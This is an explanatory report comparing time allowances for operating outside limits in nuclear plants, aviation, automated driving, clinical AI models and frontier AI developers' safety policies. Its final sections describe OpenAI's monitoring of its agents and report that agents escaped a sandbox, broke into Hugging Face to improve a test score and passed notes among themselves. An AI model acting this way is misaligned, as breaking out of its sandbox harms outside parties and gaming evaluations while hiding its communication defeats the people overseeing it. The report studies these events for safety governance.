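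The choice of date also weakened the NRC's position. The staff had picked 31 December because it gave owners five months to arrange inspections, and assistants to the commissioners asked why 5 January would be any worse. Most deadlines are hard to defend against that question, because when risk builds up gradually, a few more days never add much. A regulator who has to prove that one more day is dangerous will nearly always allow it. FirstEnergy's president told the Inspector General that if the NRC's technical staff had remained unconvinced, he would have shut the reactor down by the end of the year after a single phone call.

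### Spanair flight 5022

On 20 August 2008, a Spanair MD-82 with 172 people on board was about to leave Madrid for Gran Canaria. At the runway, the crew noticed that the probe measuring outside air temperature was overheating and returned to the stand. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives records that they had extended the flaps for this first takeoff attempt.

The probe's heater should work only in flight. According to La Voz de Lanzarote's *One year since the accident that took the lives of 154 people* (2009), which summarised the investigators' provisional report, the probe had reached 104 °C on the ground. An unheated probe seemed a minor inconvenience on a summer afternoon, and the airline deferred the repair under its minimum equipment list, with the heater disconnected.

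The aircraft taxied out again about an hour late. According to the final report, as summarised by Lacagnina (2012) for the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilots skipped important checklist items and did not extend the flaps and slats, which give the wings enough lift at low speed. The take-off warning that should have alerted them did not sound. The aircraft stalled just after lifting off, and 154 people died.

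A relay called R2-5, part of the system that senses whether the aircraft is on the ground, may link the two faults. The probe heater should work only in the air and the take-off warning only on the ground, and both depend on this relay. If it wrongly signalled that the aircraft was flying, the heater would come on at the gate and the warning would be switched off. *MD82, Madrid Barajas Spain, 2008* notes many earlier cases in the worldwide fleet where the warning failed alongside a fault in the probe heating.

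Spain's accident investigation commission, CIAIAC, examined the heater, the warning and the relay in *Report A-032/2008* (2011). In its provisional report, the commission said only that the hot probe and the silent warning "could be related" to a relay fault. According to the Aviation Safety Network's summary of the final report, the commission listed the missing warning as a contributing factor but could not reliably establish why the warning had failed. A fault in the shared relay is therefore a plausible explanation with precedents, but no one has proved it for this aircraft.

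If the relay caused the overheating, the airline was wrong to assume that disconnecting the heater dealt with the whole fault. As an illustration, if crews forget the flaps once in 100,000 take-offs and the warning is normally out of action once in 1,000, both would happen together once in 100 million take-offs. If the relay causes one in five cases of probe overheating, an aircraft with an overheating probe has a one in five chance of having no working warning, and the combined risk rises to 1 in 500,000.

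A shorter repair interval would not have prevented the accident, because it happened on the first take-off after the deferral. Testing the warning before departure might have prevented it, unless the relay failed only intermittently.

### When exceptions become normal

Davis-Besse had shown signs of trouble for years. GAO described several:

| Sign | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Unidentified coolant leakage | At most about 0.06 gallons a minute | Up to 0.8 from mid-1998, then 0.15 to 0.25 after a valve repair in 1999 |
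| Air coolers in the containment | Seldom needed cleaning | Cleaned 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001 |
| Radiation monitor filters | Changed about once a month | Clogged hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002 |

The leakage never exceeded the limit of one gallon a minute, so the NRC didn't pursue it aggressively. FirstEnergy made cleaning the coolers part of routine maintenance. A change to the platform above the vessel head would have made inspection easier, but the company put it off for more than a decade, mainly because of cost. The NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer throughout.

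The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber rings were supposed to seal the joint, but engineers had found that gas was eroding them on earlier flights, which the design did not allow for. The engineers analysed the damage, concluded that enough margin remained, and accepted it as a known risk. The next, slightly worse case then looked like a small step from what they had already accepted.

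Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that the people involved gradually came to regard the damage as normal. In her account, they mostly followed NASA's own rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. If she is right, asking staff to be more careful won't prevent such accidents, because they already think they are being careful.

In 1986 Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, criticised NASA's reasoning about safety margins. When gas eroded an O-ring a third of the way through, NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the ring was not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion was evidence that something was wrong with the design. An engineer could make the same mistake with any limit by treating a harmless excursion as a measurement of how much further the equipment can go.

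Another sociologist, Charles Perrow, thought Vaughan had put too much weight on culture and too little on power. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, he pointed to the evening before the launch, when engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised against launching in the cold and their managers overruled them. On this view, some people still saw the danger clearly but could not stop the launch.

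Both accounts fit parts of Davis-Besse. The NRC's resident inspectors did not recognise the importance of the rust and boric acid, which supports Vaughan's account. But FirstEnergy's restart schedule limited how much boric acid its staff could remove from the vessel head, and three NRC staff members initially voted for a shutdown, which is closer to Perrow's. Vaughan's account calls for outsiders with fixed criteria, who can notice when a standard has slipped, while Perrow's calls for giving engineers who already see the danger the authority to stop the plant.

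The NRC considered nozzle cracks a minor concern because they grew slowly, but engineers elsewhere judged similar evidence differently. France required extensive inspections at every refuelling, and Japan replaced the vessel heads it considered most susceptible before anyone had found cracks in them. This suggests the NRC's view was not the only reasonable one at the time.

### How often operators use and extend their allowances

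Totals for the use of time allowances are hard to find, because an operator who repairs a pump within the seven days allowed has complied with the licence, so there is no exception to count. Records of requests for extra time are clearer. US reactor owners were expected to ask for enforcement discretion only about four times a year. When the NRC set its deadline for nozzle inspections, the owners of two of the 12 high-priority reactors asked for more time, and both got it. By 2004, the NRC had existed for 28 years and had ordered an operating reactor to shut down only once, after inspectors found control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in 1987.

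The single order suggests that disputed cases normally end in a negotiated date. It doesn't prove that the NRC was lenient, since owners usually shut down by themselves when their licence requires it. There is also a financial reason to delay, because an early shutdown costs money immediately, while the consequences of a wrong decision are uncertain and come later. FirstEnergy eventually spent about $640 million on the two-year shutdown and preparing to restart.

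### What a record without accidents proves

Defenders of time allowances can cite a long and mostly harmless history. NRC officials told GAO that they made the Davis-Besse decision with the same process they used for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year. If allowances were very dangerous, that history would contain many accidents.

How much a record of harmless uses proves depends on how rare the accident is. Suppose each use of an allowance has the same probability p of causing an accident, independently of the others. The chance of n harmless uses in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest p still reasonably compatible with the record, about 3/n for large n.

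| Harmless uses in a row | Highest accident probability per use still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 24 | 12 percent |
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 |
| 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

The second row corresponds to the 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last. Their success ruled out a loss rate of one in five flights, but not one in ten.

The last row corresponds to the NRC's estimate for Davis-Besse, a risk of 1 in 200,000. Confirming that risk would take 400 years without an accident, even if all 1,500 yearly decisions were extensions of exactly this kind, which they are not. Ten years without an accident would still be compatible with a risk of 1 in 5,000, which at 1,500 decisions a year would mean an accident roughly every three years.

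A single extension that ends without an accident is almost no evidence that the risk was low. The NRC estimated the chance of a nozzle failure during the 47 days at about 0.26 percent. If the true risk had been ten times higher, the reactor would still have had a 97 percent chance of getting through the period without one. Meserve was therefore right to rely on the measured cracks, which are much better evidence about the crack model than the absence of an accident.

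Past successes are also weak evidence of safety if conditions have changed. The commission that investigated Challenger found heat damage to the O-rings on only three of 20 flights with the joints at 66 °F or warmer, but on all four flights at 63 °F or colder. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53 °F, and Challenger took off in near-freezing weather, so the successful flights in warm weather were little evidence that its launch would be safe.

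A record is more useful if it counts partial failures as well as accidents. The NRC has a programme that estimates how close significant events came to damaging a reactor core. Suppose operators have used the 72 hours for a broken diesel generator 1,000 times without an accident, but in 20 of those cases the other generator also turned out not to work. The second generator then fails about 2 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, which put the chance of losing all power during one 72-hour repair at about 1 in 60,000. The absence of accidents alone would show only that the risk is below about 1 in 330. But this calculation covers only the failures someone thought to include, and it assumes that the grid and the second generator fail independently. It would have missed both the corrosion at Davis-Besse and a relay shared by a heater and a warning.

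Even the assumption that each use carries the same risk is wrong when damage accumulates. If the NRC's inspection team was right about the four years, Davis-Besse's record of safe operation grew longer while acid thinned the vessel head. The chance that the head would fail in the following month rose throughout that time, and only an inspection of the steel could have shown it.

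## AI components that leave their approved operating conditions

Unlike a pump that fails its test, an AI component can become unreliable without being faulty, because the conditions around it have changed. An automated system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work safely. An automated car's domain might be motorways with visible lane markings, in dry weather, below a certain speed.

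The edge of the domain works like an operating limit. A car that drives into thick fog may have left its domain, but it hasn't crashed, and a person may still have time to take over.

### Ten seconds to take over

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the timing for automated driving systems that steer, accelerate and brake for long periods on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original text, which took effect in January 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h if the car can also change lanes by itself to stop safely. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation.

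While the system drives, the person behind the wheel may be watching something on the car's screen. If the car can't continue alone, it issues a transition demand (a request to take over) and switches off that screen content.

| Situation | What the car does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a fault | Issues a transition demand | On detection |
| Driver hasn't taken over | Escalates the warning, with vibration if the car is moving | At most 4 seconds after the demand |
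| Driver still hasn't taken over | Starts a minimum risk manoeuvre | At least 10 seconds after the demand |
| Severe fault in the car or the system | May start the manoeuvre without waiting | Immediately |

In a minimum risk manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It should stop in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder, or its own lane if it can't change lanes. This safe state therefore has its own transition risk. The driver has to restart the engine before using the system again.

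The ten seconds are a minimum, whereas a reactor's completion time is a maximum. The minimum ensures that the car does not stop waiting for the driver too soon. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the regulation also requires the demand to come early enough that the car can stop before the exit if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s², so the demand has to come at least 524 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres are enough.

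Unplanned events are harder to handle. If a car is travelling at 130 km/h when its system detects a fog bank 200 metres ahead, it will enter the fog in about five and a half seconds unless it slows down. The system may then have to drive outside its domain for the rest of the ten seconds. The regulation requires it to keep operating during this time and lets it reduce speed, which is a compensatory measure.

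When a collision is imminent, however, the car must brake or swerve at once, much as a reactor has no grace period at a safety limit.

The car also has to check that the driver is available to take over. It must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it gives a warning, and after at most 15 seconds it issues a transition demand. If a driver falls asleep just after passing this check, the car can take 55 seconds (the 30, the 15 and the ten) to start braking. At 130 km/h, it travels two kilometres in that time. This is acceptable only because the system can still drive normally for most of those 55 seconds.

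These figures come from the 2023 text. The Council of the EU listed Regulation No. 157 as one that the UN's vehicle forum might amend in June 2026.

### How long drivers need

*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume control from an automated car. The car was travelling at 70 mph and prompted them to take over in non-emergency conditions. Drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds when they had no other task, with a median of about 4.6 seconds. When they had been reading, the median rose to about 6 seconds and the longest time was 21 seconds.

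Ten seconds would have been enough for most of these drivers, but not all. The slow drivers had no reason to hurry, and a vibrating seat might have made them respond faster. Still, a system with a deadline based on the median response time will regularly stop cars whose drivers were about to respond.

*Transition to Manual* (Merat et al., 2014), another simulator study, found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after taking the wheel to steer steadily again. Under Regulation No. 157, a driver can end the transition demand by holding the wheel and looking at the road. These actions show that the driver is attentive, but not whether he or she has understood the traffic yet. A nine-second handover meets the rule but may still leave the driver steering unsteadily in the fog.

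### Cars without a driver

In June 2026 the UN forum adopted rules for fully automated driving, which will become Regulation No. 185. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must show that it poses no unreasonable risk and must monitor its performance on the road. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so they can apply to these vehicles, including those without a steering wheel or pedals.

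A car that nobody can drive has no one to answer a transition demand, so the system has to handle its own exit from the domain, usually by finding somewhere to stop. The time this takes depends on the road rather than on a person. It takes a few seconds beside an empty hard shoulder, but perhaps minutes in a long tunnel. Removing the driver eliminates the slowest and least predictable part of the sequence, but also the only backup that doesn't share the car's sensors and software.

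GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) shows that the working party revised the exact fallback requirements late, between April and June. Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM expected them to take effect within about a month, while the working party's secretary gave January 2027 in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. January seems more likely, because Regulation No. 157 also took about seven months to take effect after its adoption in June 2020.

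### Recognising the edge of the domain

A timed handover helps only if the system notices that it needs one. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, describes three kinds of automatic monitor:

- an environment monitor checks whether the inputs are within the range for which the system is known to be safe;
- a health monitor looks for signs of uncertainty inside the AI component;
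- a behaviour monitor checks whether the outputs stay within safe bounds.

An environment monitor is simple to build if the limit is a speed or a position on a map. A monitor that decides whether a camera image has enough light for the AI to recognise objects is much harder to build. It can learn what normal images look like from the AI's training data, but it then has the same gaps as the AI. Adelard therefore advises against relying heavily on monitors to detect unfamiliar inputs. It also warns that an AI's confidence value is not a probability and should not be used in a reliability calculation.

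Behaviour monitors can be more dependable because they don't have to interpret the input. A mechanical stop can prevent a valve from opening too far, whatever the AI commands. But tighter bounds also restrict the useful things the AI can do, and when outputs are complex, it may be impossible to list all the dangerous ones.

Adelard places the normal operational envelope inside two larger regions, one where the system is safe and one where it works effectively. If the AI leaves the envelope but stays inside both regions, it may recover without intervention. The monitors should intervene once it leaves either region. The area outside the envelope but inside both regions resembles the band between the suppression pool's normal limit and 110 °F, except that Adelard defines this area only by the system's state and sets no deadline for recovery.

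### Learning the domain from data

Experts usually write the operating domain by hand as a list of permitted ranges, which can miss dangerous combinations. For example, a car's speed and the sharpness of a bend may each be within range even though the car can't take that bend at that speed.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the domain from recorded operation instead. Each recorded condition becomes the centre of a bell-shaped curve, which gives a score of 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 further away. A new condition x gets a score from every curve, and the method combines them:

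α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

If three nearby recordings give scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.84. The curves are wider where recordings lie close together, so an isolated recording adds to the total only for conditions very similar to its own.

The engineer then needs a threshold score below which a condition counts as outside the domain. The method sets aside some valid recordings and uses them to choose the threshold so that only a chosen share of valid conditions, such as 10 percent, should score below it. If the data include conditions known to be outside the domain, the method narrows the nearby curves until those conditions score below a fixed maximum.

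Christensen and colleagues tried this on artificial domains whose true shape they knew, and on two parts of a future collision avoidance system for aircraft. One part advises pilots to climb or descend, and the other advises them to turn. For each part, they generated a million test conditions, half spread evenly over a slightly enlarged range and half close to recorded conditions.

| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
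|---|---|---|
| Recorded conditions | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Threshold for 10 percent false exclusions | 0.9923 | 0.9861 |
| Valid test conditions accepted at that threshold | 59.2% | 46.1% |
| Valid test conditions accepted at the lowest positive threshold | 63.3% | 65.5% |

More than 99 percent of the conditions the method accepted were inside the domain. It erred mostly by rejecting valid conditions, about two in five for the vertical system and more than half for the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the true domain. Flights that resemble the recordings should produce far fewer false alarms, close to the 10 percent target.

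In another test, the researchers removed a region from the vertical system's data. The tightest convex boundary around the remaining points wrongly included 54.7 percent of the test points from the removed region. The new method wrongly included 4.2 percent, or 0.55 percent when given examples of what to exclude.

Because the score falls gradually, Christensen and colleagues suggest graded warning zones, in which the system alerts its operator or switches to a reduced mode before it reaches the hard boundary. This would provide the early warning that a timed handover needs. However, the aircraft results suggest that the zones could be thin. For the vertical system, only about 4 percent of the valid test conditions scored between the lowest positive threshold and 0.9923, compared with 19 percent for the horizontal system. An aircraft could cross such a narrow zone quickly. The score doesn't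 measure how fast the aircraft is moving through the zone, so an engineer would need the score's rate of change to estimate the time left.

More fundamentally, the method learns where a system has operated, not where it is safe to operate. If pilots often flew in a dangerous condition, the method includes that condition in the domain. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they have not tested the method with operating conditions that shift after development or with mislabelled data. They present the result as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case.

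*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. One of the types of claim it lists is the constraint-based claim, which suits a system that is safe only within stated limits. If tests on dry motorways support the claim that a car is safe, the claim lapses when it starts to snow, because the tests don't show whether the car drives well in snow. The NRC likewise treats a reactor outside its assumed starting values as not shown to be safe.

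The safety claim for an AI component can also lapse when the model changes, even if operating conditions such as the weather stay within approved limits. Lee and colleagues note that many applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice, so the owner can't assume that the approved version is still in use. Retraining a model to fix a fault can also undermine the claim. According to Adelard, retraining should be expected to introduce new errors as well as remove old ones, possibly in areas unrelated to the change. A retrained model therefore needs most of its original tests again, whereas a repaired pump needs only a test of the pump itself.

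### Slow drift in clinical models

Hospitals use models that take a patient's medical records and estimate the risk of complications. Such a model can leave its approved operating conditions over several years, as patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Each day looks much like the one before, so there is no sudden change to detect.

Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury*, built seven models that predict kidney injury in hospital patients and tested them on nine later years of admissions. All seven still ranked patients well from low to high risk, but their calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual frequencies, got worse, and they increasingly overestimated the risk. The error stayed small for the neural network and another machine learning model but grew for the regression models. A hospital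 that checked only the ranking would have missed this, and a doctor who treated every patient with a predicted risk above 10 percent would have treated more and more patients unnecessarily.

Drift can also be abrupt. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) examines a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the pandemic arrived, daily alerts rose by 43 percent although the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9 to 21 percent. Some of these patients were sicker, so the increase doesn't measure how much accuracy the model lost. But staff had to handle more than twice as many alerts per patient, and the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020.

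The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on predetermined change control plans (2024) lets a manufacturer get advance approval for specified updates to a model and the tests each update must pass. The guidance doesn't set a general accuracy level at which a model must be corrected, or a deadline for correcting it. A manufacturer could write both into its own plan, which would give the model something like an operating limit with a completion time.

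Such a completion time would have the weakness of every clock that starts at discovery. Suppose a model predicts that 10 percent of patients will develop a complication and the true figure has fallen to 8 percent. With n patients, chance alone typically shifts the observed share by

√(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ n)

The hospital needs 900 patients for the gap of 2 percentage points to be twice that size. If it admits 300 suitable patients a month, this takes three months, plus the time until their outcomes are known. Pooling data with two similar hospitals would cut the three months to one, which would shorten the total much more than reducing the repair time from 30 days to ten.

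### What the nuclear regulators say

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US (CNSC, ONR and NRC) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The paper shows how people who work with completion times think about AI components, though it is neither a requirement nor formal guidance.

They state that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. Without that probability, an owner can't put the component into a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in the usual way. The analyst doesn't know how much the core damage frequency rises when the component is outside its domain, and that increase is needed to calculate a risk-informed completion time (RICT).

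The regulators advise plant owners to make sure that an AI failure is either harmless or mitigated by more robust systems. For example, conventional equipment can limit the AI's outputs to a range in which every value is safe. An analyst could then make the pessimistic assumption that the AI always fails, and calculate the plant's risk from the reliability of the equipment around it. If that risk is acceptable, the AI can keep running outside its domain while someone investigates.

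The backup may also be a person. The regulators ask owners to consider how the operator learns that they need to intervene, how the handover works, and when control may return to the AI. They distinguish AI whose outputs people can check before acting on them from AI that acts too fast for that. They also warn that an operator who has watched an AI work well for months may become complacent and stop checking it, and would then no longer be an effective backup. The Swedish and US completion times assume that the remaining train is as good on the day of the fault as it was in its last test. When the backup is a person, that assumption gets weaker as the AI performs better.

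The paper treats drift as a reason for more frequent maintenance and suggests monitoring for it automatically. It also mentions that several reactors might use the same AI system, so one flaw could affect all of them. When one plant finds such a flaw, the others are known to have it too, even if their own monitors show nothing. Setting repair times separately for each plant would then not account for the combined risk.

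### Seconds for a handover, days for a repair

A driver gets ten seconds and a reactor operator gets 72 hours because the hazard rates are so different. Suppose, for illustration, that a car driving in thick fog, outside its approved operating conditions, would crash on average once every 100 hours. The risk of a crash would be 1 in 36,000 over ten seconds but about one in two over 72 hours, so no manufacturer could justify letting the car keep driving while an engineer improved its software.

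Once the driver has taken over, the repair is less urgent, and the manufacturer can spend months on the software without adding any risk from the fog. A hospital that switches off its sepsis model can also take its time, provided nurses can still recognise sepsis without it. The repair needs a deadline mainly when the AI stays in use, as a drifting kidney model might, or when the fallback is worse than the normal arrangement.

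The fallback can be worse than the faulty AI. If a hospital has reduced its staff because the model works well, the remaining staff could miss more patients with the model off than with it on and raising too many false alarms. The hospital then has to compare the risk of switching the model off with the risk of leaving it on, as a reactor operator does when a broken pump is also needed for the shutdown. It can do this only if, before the model failed, it measured how well its staff work without the model.

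## Time allowances at AI developers: policies, law and practice

The largest AI developers have written policies for models that could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-protected computer systems. Each policy names capability levels at which the developer needs stronger safeguards. Such a level is like the reactor pressure above which two emergency pumps must be ready. It is not a safety limit, because a model that reaches it hasn't harmed anyone yet. If a model reaches the level before the safeguards are ready, the developer is like an operator who doesn't meet an LCO.

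When a reactor is outside its operating limits, its licence gives the operator a permitted interim state, a time limit and a required end state. AI developers' policies mostly leave out the time limit.

### What the policies allow

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* came closest to an LCO in its version of May 2025. If a model needed the stronger safeguards that Anthropic called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) and the company couldn't put them in place immediately, it promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were ready. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, gives weakening the model and postponing its release as examples of interim measures. However, "promptly" set no specific time limit, and Anthropic itself judged which risk was acceptable.

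In February 2025, shortly before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff warned that the model might help people make biological weapons. According to Infobae, Anthropic held the model back, tested it for almost a week and concluded that it was less capable than feared. Anthropic could wait safely because the public wasn't using the model yet, just as an airline can hold an aircraft at the gate. A reactor operator who suspects a fault, by contrast, usually keeps the reactor running until someone confirms the fault.

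Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy in February 2026 and describes it as a comprehensive rewrite. The company now publishes its safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and estimates the risk from all its deployed models in Risk Reports. Version 3.1, from April, clarified that Anthropic can still pause development whenever it sees fit, even if the policy doesn't require it. A reactor operator can also shut down at any time, but must do so in the cases its licence specifies. Anthropic had previously committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew the company's ability to manage them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

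The newer versions add some outside control over the risk estimate. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable, can request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

Anthropic can also change its own policy, whereas a reactor owner needs the NRC's approval to extend a completion time. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, before it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had dropped this promise by the time it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels work, that the policy still defined capability thresholds for ASL-4, and that its board approves all changes after consulting the trust.

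The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development, even for a model it never plans to release. A High model can therefore stay in development indefinitely. That is reasonable if the danger comes from outside users, but not if the model might break into other computers while OpenAI is testing it. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

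Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" in a similar way. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies before Anthropic rewrote its own. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient.

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Each signatory defines in advance how much risk it will accept. If a model's risks are higher than that, the developer has to reduce them before it continues, and may have to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market.

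| Policy | Threshold | Permitted interim state | Time limit | Required end state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Model needs ASL-3 safeguards | Interim measures that keep the risk acceptable | "Promptly" | ASL-3 safeguards in place |
| Anthropic, version 3 | Capability thresholds | Operation at the risk described in Risk Reports | None in days | Public safety goals; pausing is optional |
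| OpenAI, High | High capability | Development without deployment | None | Risks sufficiently minimised before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | Critical capability | Development with safeguards | None | Risks sufficiently minimised, released or not |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability level | Development while the company prepares its response | None | Adequate safeguards before general release |
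| EU Code | The developer's own criteria | Work to reduce the risk | None in days | Acceptable risk before continuing |

### A clock of thirty minutes

OpenAI has one rule with a time limit, for the software that monitors its models at work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes it. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system picks up concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

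These 30 minutes are for finding out whether a violation has happened. They don't allow a known violation to continue, so the rule keeps the distinction between operating limits and safety limits. But an AI agent, a model that acts on its own through software tools, might take one action every ten seconds. If the alert took 30 minutes and the teams then used their full 30 minutes, the agent could take 360 actions before anyone stopped it, and a thousand agents could take 360,000.

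OpenAI estimates that the monitoring also adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covers, so a research team in a hurry has a reason to want less of it.

### Evaluation intervals and buffers

Regular evaluations limit how long a developer can be unaware of a dangerous capability, just as regular tests limit how long a broken pump can go unnoticed. Anthropic's first policy required it to repeat the evaluations every three months. The policy also had a sixfold buffer, so an evaluation should give warning when the model had only a sixth of the effective compute that would make it dangerous. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. The buffer serves the same purpose as the gap between a trip setpoint and the analytical limit.

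If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, a buffer b lasts

ln b ÷ ln g years

The developer may already have used up part of this time when the next evaluation comes round. The rest is available for building safeguards. With a sixfold buffer and illustrative growth rates, this gives:

| Growth of effective compute per year | Buffer lasts | Left after a 3-month interval | Left after a 6-month interval |
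|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 9.3 months | 6.3 months | 3.3 months |
| 30-fold | 6.3 months | 3.3 months | 10 days |
| 100-fold | 4.7 months | 1.7 months | None |

In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. This delay hardly matters, since a reactor owner may do a three-month test about three weeks late. Anthropic then extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushing them, and that change has a much larger effect than the delay. It also reported that in one domain it hadn't designed the evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods couldn't predict the buffer with confidence. The company considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving smoothly. But nobody can tell whether six months is short enough without knowing the buffer's size.

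Some of the evaluations also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. Leaving these out can understate what the model can do.

Developers can also measure the interval between evaluations in compute instead of months. OpenAI's first draft framework, from 2023, called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate at every sixfold increase, as well as after every three months of fine-tuning. Compute doubles every 3.6 months if it grows tenfold per year, and every 1.8 months if it grows a hundredfold. Evaluations tied to compute therefore become more frequent as growth speeds up, while those set in months do not. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast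 as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. At that pace, a six-month interval covers as much progress as a year did before.

Evaluations can also become inconclusive. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had reached the threshold. This is a sensible way to treat an unreliable instrument, and is similar to how reactor operators put a failed instrument channel into its tripped state.

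### Reporting deadlines

Laws on AI do contain precise time limits, but these are for reporting incidents:

| Rule | Incident | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | Within 5 days |
| EU Code | Death of a person | Within 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment | Within 15 days |
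| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incident | Within 72 hours |

None of these deadlines governs whether the model may keep running in the meantime. A developer could report an incident on time while leaving the model online, and would still break the law by reporting late even if it had switched the model off within a minute. When a reactor exceeds a safety limit, its operator must both shut it down and notify the NRC. The reporting periods start only when the developer learns of the incident, so they don't limit how long it can go unnoticed.

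According to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, the two state laws apply only to incidents that pose a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and Booth reports that no law required OpenAI to disclose it. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the version the legislature originally passed would have required disclosure.

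### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with access to one internal service for downloading approved programs. According to Booth, they found a previously unknown flaw in that service, broke into other OpenAI systems and reached the internet. They worked out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have material about the test, and broke into its systems to get a better score.

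OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI found out on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were the likely attackers, and said so publicly the next day. After such a long delay, giving staff 30 minutes to stop the agents rather than none makes almost no difference.

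An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company ran its evaluations on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, adds that the agents had been passing notes to one another for months before the attack. Regular checks of those notes might have revealed the problem while it was still inside OpenAI.

### OpenAI's August pause

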